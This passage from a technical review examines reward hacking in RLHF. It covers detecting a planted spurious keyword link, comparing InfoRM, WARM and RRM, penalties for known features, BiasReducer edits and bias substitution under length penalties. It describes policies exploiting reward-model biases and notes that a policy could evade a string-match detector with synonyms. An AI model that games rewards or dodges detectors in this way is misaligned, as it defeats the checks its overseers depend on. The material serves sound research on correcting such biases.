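### Looking for two kinds of response

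Hahm and colleagues propose a test for developers who suspect a link but don't know the feature. It relies on a symptom of their own policy, which answers some prompts in two distinct ways, one good and one poor. They ran these steps on each of 200 prompts:

1. Sample 512 responses from the policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Turn each response into a vector, using the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B at the response's final token.
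3. Label the higher-scoring half "high" and the rest "low". On 256 of the responses, fit a linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the two labels.
4. Project the other 256 responses onto this direction, so that each becomes a single number.
5. Apply the dip test, which checks whether the numbers form more than one peak, and flag the prompt if the p-value is below 0.01.

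Holding out half of the responses matters because the vectors have thousands of dimensions. With that many dimensions, some direction will separate almost any 256 responses by label, even if the labels are random.

The test flagged 50 of the 200 prompts for the policy with the planted link and only two for a model fine-tuned on ordinary HH-RLHF data, a clear difference for screening whole models. It was much worse at identifying the prompts that caused the problem, which in this policy were mainly those containing "can you". Its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.56, so about 22 of the 50 flagged prompts contained the phrase, out of roughly 39 in the sample. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.74, meaning that a prompt with the phrase showed stronger evidence of two peaks than one without it about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

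Hahm and colleagues report a false positive rate of 56%, but that figure is the share of flagged prompts that lacked the phrase. Of the roughly 161 prompts without the phrase, the test flagged 28, or about 17%. Some of those flags may be correct, since the policy also used the keyword in 11.8% of its responses to such prompts. Others are wrong, because none of the 512 responses contained the keyword. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the reward model was responding to differences in quality among answers without the keyword.

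The test would probably miss weaker links. Two equally large groups of normally distributed values show two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and the planted policy had learned from deliberately extreme examples. An ordinary model can also produce two groups harmlessly, for instance by refusing a borderline request half the time. A flag also doesn't identify the feature. Hahm and colleagues counted the most common phrases in the flagged prompts and found "can you". Comparing the words in high-reward and low-reward responses would be a more direct way to find "AI".

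### Reward models that don't need the feature's name

Hahm and colleagues also tried three published methods for making reward models rely less on spurious features, none of which requires specifying the features.

InfoRM trains the reward model with an information bottleneck, an objective that favors internal representations that keep as much information as possible about which response won and as little as possible about the response's text. This should remove irrelevant details. In biased data, however, the keyword predicts the winner and takes very little information to record, so the objective does not favor discarding it.

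WARM trains several reward models from the same starting point with different settings and averages their parameters. Averaging tends to cancel errors peculiar to one model, but not a preference for the keyword, because all the models learn that preference from the same labels.

RRM adds pairs made by shuffling responses between prompts. It combines each prompt's own two responses with four from two other prompts, which makes 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, and eight mix a response written for the prompt with one from another prompt, with the former labeled the winner. The remaining six contain only responses from other prompts and are labeled ties. Across the eight mixed pairs, a property that can be spotted without reading the prompt, such as bold text, is equally common among winners and losers.

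Hahm and colleagues ran PPO with each reward model on the policy with the planted link, and the table shows the results. A win rate of 0.5 against the initial policy means no improvement.

| Reward model | Highest feature rate | Win rate reached | Win rate from switching alone | "AI" version wins matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | Above 0.90 | 0.90 | 96.8% |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 62.6% |
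| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 87.0% |

The fourth column gives the win rate expected if the policy kept writing the same two kinds of answer and changed only how often it wrote each. If an answer with the keyword always beats a plain one, and two answers of the same kind tie on average, then raising the feature rate from 0.194 to $f$ gives a win rate of $0.5 + (f - 0.194)/2$. InfoRM and RRM both had win rates below this value. They slowed the switch to keyword answers, but these figures give no evidence that the policy learned to write better plain ones. An effective remedy would combine a low feature rate with a high win rate, well above the calculated value.

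On matched pairs, the standard reward model preferred the keyword in 76.9% of cases, and only RRM preferred it less often. InfoRM and WARM gave the keyword almost the same average bonus (0.60 and 0.64) as the standard model (0.61), but their scores varied less, so the bonus decided more of the pairs. This suggests that these methods removed noise but not the preference.

Under best-of-N, the feature rate rose almost identically with all three because they separated the good keyword answers from the poor plain ones by about the same amount. In the published averages, this reward gap on the policy's own responses was 2.3 standard deviations for InfoRM, 2.2 for WARM and 2.1 for RRM, compared with 2.2 for the standard model. It's less clear why PPO moved more slowly with InfoRM and RRM, since it moved fastest with WARM, which had the smallest gap in raw reward.

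### Why RRM did better in its own test

RRM had looked more promising when Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested it on a feature they had planted. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the chosen responses in 700,000 preference pairs, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM version. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model, and added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random. The response that scored highest contained the phrase less often with RRM than with the ordinary model.

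This problem was easier than the one posed by the keyword data. About 90% of the chosen responses didn't contain the phrase, so the reward model could learn from them what a good answer looks like without it. The phrase was also unrelated to quality, so a perfect judge of quality would have picked responses with the phrase about as often as the researchers had added it. In the keyword data, the same judge would pick "AI" answers far more often than the planted policy writes them.

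RRM also assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt, and so should be preferred to a good answer to a different question. This is reasonable for most public datasets, but many rejected answers in the keyword data are harmful. The added pairs therefore train the reward model to prefer harmful advice as long as it is on topic, which may partly explain the disappointing win rate.

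On ordinary data, the method improved overall results but reduced accuracy on reasoning questions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9b-it with DPO on pairs labelled by each reward model. With RRM's labels, the trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5% instead of 33.5%, and its answers averaged 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. RRM's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.2% instead of 80.6%, but on the reasoning questions it was 90.6% instead of 94.6%.

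### Collecting new pairs from the optimised policy

Another option is to repeat the whole procedure with new preference data. After each round of PPO, Hahm and colleagues took the best-performing policy, generated four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and used GPT-4.1 to rank them. They added the resulting pairs to the dataset, trained a new reward model on all the data collected so far, and restarted PPO from the initial policy.

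The feature rate climbed in the second and third rounds as it had in the first. It rose more slowly in the fourth and only a little in the fifth, but by then the win rate was also improving more slowly. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Pairs in the dataset | "AI" only in chosen | "AI" only in rejected | "AI" in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 2,110 (41%) | Fewer than 10 | 160 (3%) |
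| 2 | 7,680 | 2,190 (29%) | Fewer than 10 | 2,640 (34%) |
| 3 | 10,240 | 2,300 (22%) | Fewer than 10 | 5,090 (50%) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 2,340 (18%) | Fewer than 10 | 7,600 (59%) |
| 5 | 15,360 | 2,590 (17%) | Fewer than 10 | 9,910 (65%) |

Hahm and colleagues attribute the change to the falling share of pairs with the keyword only in the chosen response. But the number of such pairs rose, and when only one response had the keyword, it was still almost always the chosen one. The difference was thousands of new pairs with the keyword in both responses. These pairs can only teach the reward model to tell better keyword responses from worse ones. A reward model that judges quality more accurately relies less on the keyword as a clue, which fits the slower rise.

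The new pairs contained almost no good plain answers (ones without the keyword), because the policy used the keyword nearly every time. Each round of PPO also restarted from the initial policy, whose plain answers were mostly poor, so its quickest way to improve was still to switch to keyword answers. A reward model that rewarded this switch less lowered both the feature rate and the win rate. Breaking the link between the keyword and quality would require good plain answers, perhaps from another model, paired with worse answers that contain the keyword.

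### Subtracting a penalty for a known feature

Once developers know the feature, they can subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that has it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops the feature from spreading. They consider all policies that use the feature no more often than the initial policy does, and look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that optimisation would otherwise reach. Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one, and that ordinary optimisation reaches it if the reward is changed to $r - \lambda^{\star} s$, with

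$$\lambda^{\star} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\kappa r}$ over the initial policy's responses with and without the feature. The formula follows from the one for the feature rate. Optimisation multiplies the odds of the feature by $m_1/m_0$, a penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies them by $e^{-\kappa\lambda}$, and the two factors cancel at $\lambda^{\star}$. If the feature would have become rarer without a penalty, the penalty is zero.

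Suppose a policy has four possible responses and $\kappa = 1$. The feature itself adds 1 to the reward and good content adds 2.

| Response | Reward | Initial policy | Optimised, no penalty | Optimised, penalty of 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, poor | 0 | 60% | 11.5% | 23.1% |
| Plain, good | 2 | 20% | 28.3% | 56.9% |
| With feature, poor | 1 | 5% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| With feature, good | 3 | 15% | 57.6% | 19.1% |

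Here $m_1$ is 15.7 and $m_0$ is 2.6, so $\lambda^{\star} = \ln 6.06$, or 1.80. The penalty keeps the feature rate at 20%, whereas without it the rate rises to 60%. The share of good answers rises from 35% to 76% with the penalty and to 86% without it.

The penalty needed to keep the feature rate from rising is larger than the 1 point that the feature adds to the reward, because responses with the feature are also more often good. Subtracting only 1 point would give equally good answers the same reward whether or not they contain the feature, but the feature rate would still rise to 36%. A penalty large enough to prevent the rise would score good answers with the feature below equally good answers without it.

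This does little harm in the example because the policy already writes some good plain answers, but the planted keyword policy mostly doesn't. Holding its keyword rate at 19.4% would leave about four in five answers plain, and their quality would improve only if training produced better plain answers than the policy usually writes.

The theorem covers one prompt at a time. Estimating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of compute and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate constant. They didn't test either version, but they cite an experiment from 2024 in which subtracting a measure of agreement with the user reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Both versions need a reliable detector. The detector for "AI" is a string match, which a policy could evade by writing "machine learning". The detector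 for sycophancy is a model's judgement, and optimisation may find flattering answers that the model doesn't flag.

### Changing the pairs or the reward model

When the spurious feature is known, the simplest response is to delete the pairs that contain it. After Zhang and colleagues did this, their reward model no longer favoured bold text, but they lost more than half of their base dataset. Filtering the strong keyword dataset in the same way would leave about 2,840 pairs of plain answers. Since this policy's plain answers are mostly poor, the reward model would train on very few good ones.

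A two-head reward model can reduce the bias without discarding data. ODIN, designed for length bias, trains one head to track length and the other to score quality without correlating with length, then uses only the quality score. In the comparison by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, DPO with ODIN produced answers averaging 1,559 characters, compared with 2,416 with the ordinary reward model. The length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 48.3%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 41.1% to 37.1%.

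Forcing a quality score to be uncorrelated with a feature can overcorrect when the feature really is correlated with quality. In the earlier linear model, with a quality gap of 2 and $k = 0.7$, the reward model gives the feature a bonus of 0.6. Removing all correlation turns this into a penalty of 1.4, so the measured quality of a response with the feature has to be 2 points higher than that of a plain one to get the same score. In the keyword data, where the gap is huge, removing all correlation would erase most of what the reward model has learned about quality.

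Counterfactual pairs avoid this by holding quality constant. If two responses differ only in the feature and the label is a tie, the toy reward model can lower its loss only by moving the feature's weight $b$ towards zero, and the quality weight $a$ doesn't change. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), uses ties of this kind along with pairs that differ in a single real merit such as accuracy. The paper reports that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on synthetic pairs that counter a known preference, such as the one for jargon. This lowered the rate at which the models disagreed with people on matched pairs from 39.4% to 32.5%.

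Hahm and colleagues didn't try counterfactual pairs on the keyword data. A few hundred inserted pairs were enough to create a preference for bold text, so a similar number might be enough to remove such a preference. Removing it would fix the reward model but leave the link in the policy.

Other methods edit a finished reward model. In mechanistic reward shaping, Fein and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to find a direction that corresponds to a bias. They then remove that direction's contribution to the reward. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare a set of edits in advance and choose among them for each new dataset. The edits cover seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji.

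BiasReducer changes only the last layer, which turns the model's activations into a score. For each attribute, it learns a detector, partly from controlled rewrites that, for example, make a response longer or more confident. It then finds the direction in the activations that varies with the detector's output, and reduces the last layer's weight along that direction as far as it can without losing too much accuracy on held-out pairs. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they covary with the reward and how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking requires responses but no labels.

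The table gives the average accuracy of five reward models on three tests in which style tends to mislead. The counterfactual column gives accuracy after Liu, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on their own rewritten pairs.

| Test | Original | RRM-style fine-tuning | Counterfactual pairs | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
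| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, 18 points on Arena-StyleConflict, only brings the reward models to about chance. They no longer favor style over substance there, but they still can't reliably pick the better answer.

The edits also helped in policy training. Liu, Miao and colleagues used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. With the original reward model, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited one, they averaged 285 words, and an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated their quality slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was the same with either version, but the sycophancy score was 0.03 with the edited one and 0.11 with the original. All these runs used versions of the same reward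 model, which had gained more than average from the edits on all three tests.

Another approach is to specify the qualities a reward should measure rather than the features it should ignore. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria and used a weighted sum of 89 of the scores as a reward. The weights are fitted to preference rankings, but developers can inspect and change them. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy, and penalising that criterion made the trained models much less sensitive to the user's stated opinion. When the preference labels contained a gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced it, while the criteria-based reward reproduced much less of it.

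A rubric with no criterion for mentioning AI can't reward the keyword directly, but it would still give high scores to the planted policy's keyword answers because they are the helpful and safe ones.

### When a correction shifts the problem elsewhere

Spurious features often correlate with each other as well as with quality, so removing the reward for one can make a policy rely on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate this with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

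| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as designed and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those two things would have called it a success. Sycophancy didn't change significantly either. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both.

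The evidence for substitution in the strict sense is weaker. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may have lost accuracy because they left out useful reasoning, and they may sound more confident because they have less room for hedges. If so, the penalty was too strong, and the policy need not have learned to express confidence as a new source of reward. The experiment also covers only one policy and one reward model.

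Lamparth and colleagues found further problems when they re-tested published corrections. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But optimisation compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them with a larger length bias than before. On maths questions, all five reward models ended up favouring longer answers. Lamparth and Fein also re-tested their own earlier method, mechanistic reward shaping, which still improved the answers chosen by best-of-N with four of the five reward models.

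They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct four initial policies with the same reward model, correction and test responses, but four different outcomes after optimisation. This is a worst case, so test-set scores may still be useful as a guide.

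A test plan therefore has to include optimised policies. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training or selecting with the reward model both before and after the correction, starting from at least two policies of different origin. For each run, the developer should measure real quality, the targeted feature, and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer should also check the spread of the rewards, because a correction that shrinks all rewards weakens optimisation and can make every feature look better controlled. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had all the evidence needed to show that it removed a bias without shifting it to another feature.

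For a planted keyword, the tracked features should include near-synonyms such as "machine learning" and other words that were common in the good answers. Feature rates should also be compared at equal win rates, because InfoRM and RRM kept the keyword rarer partly by improving the policy less. Even then, the result covers only the tracked features.
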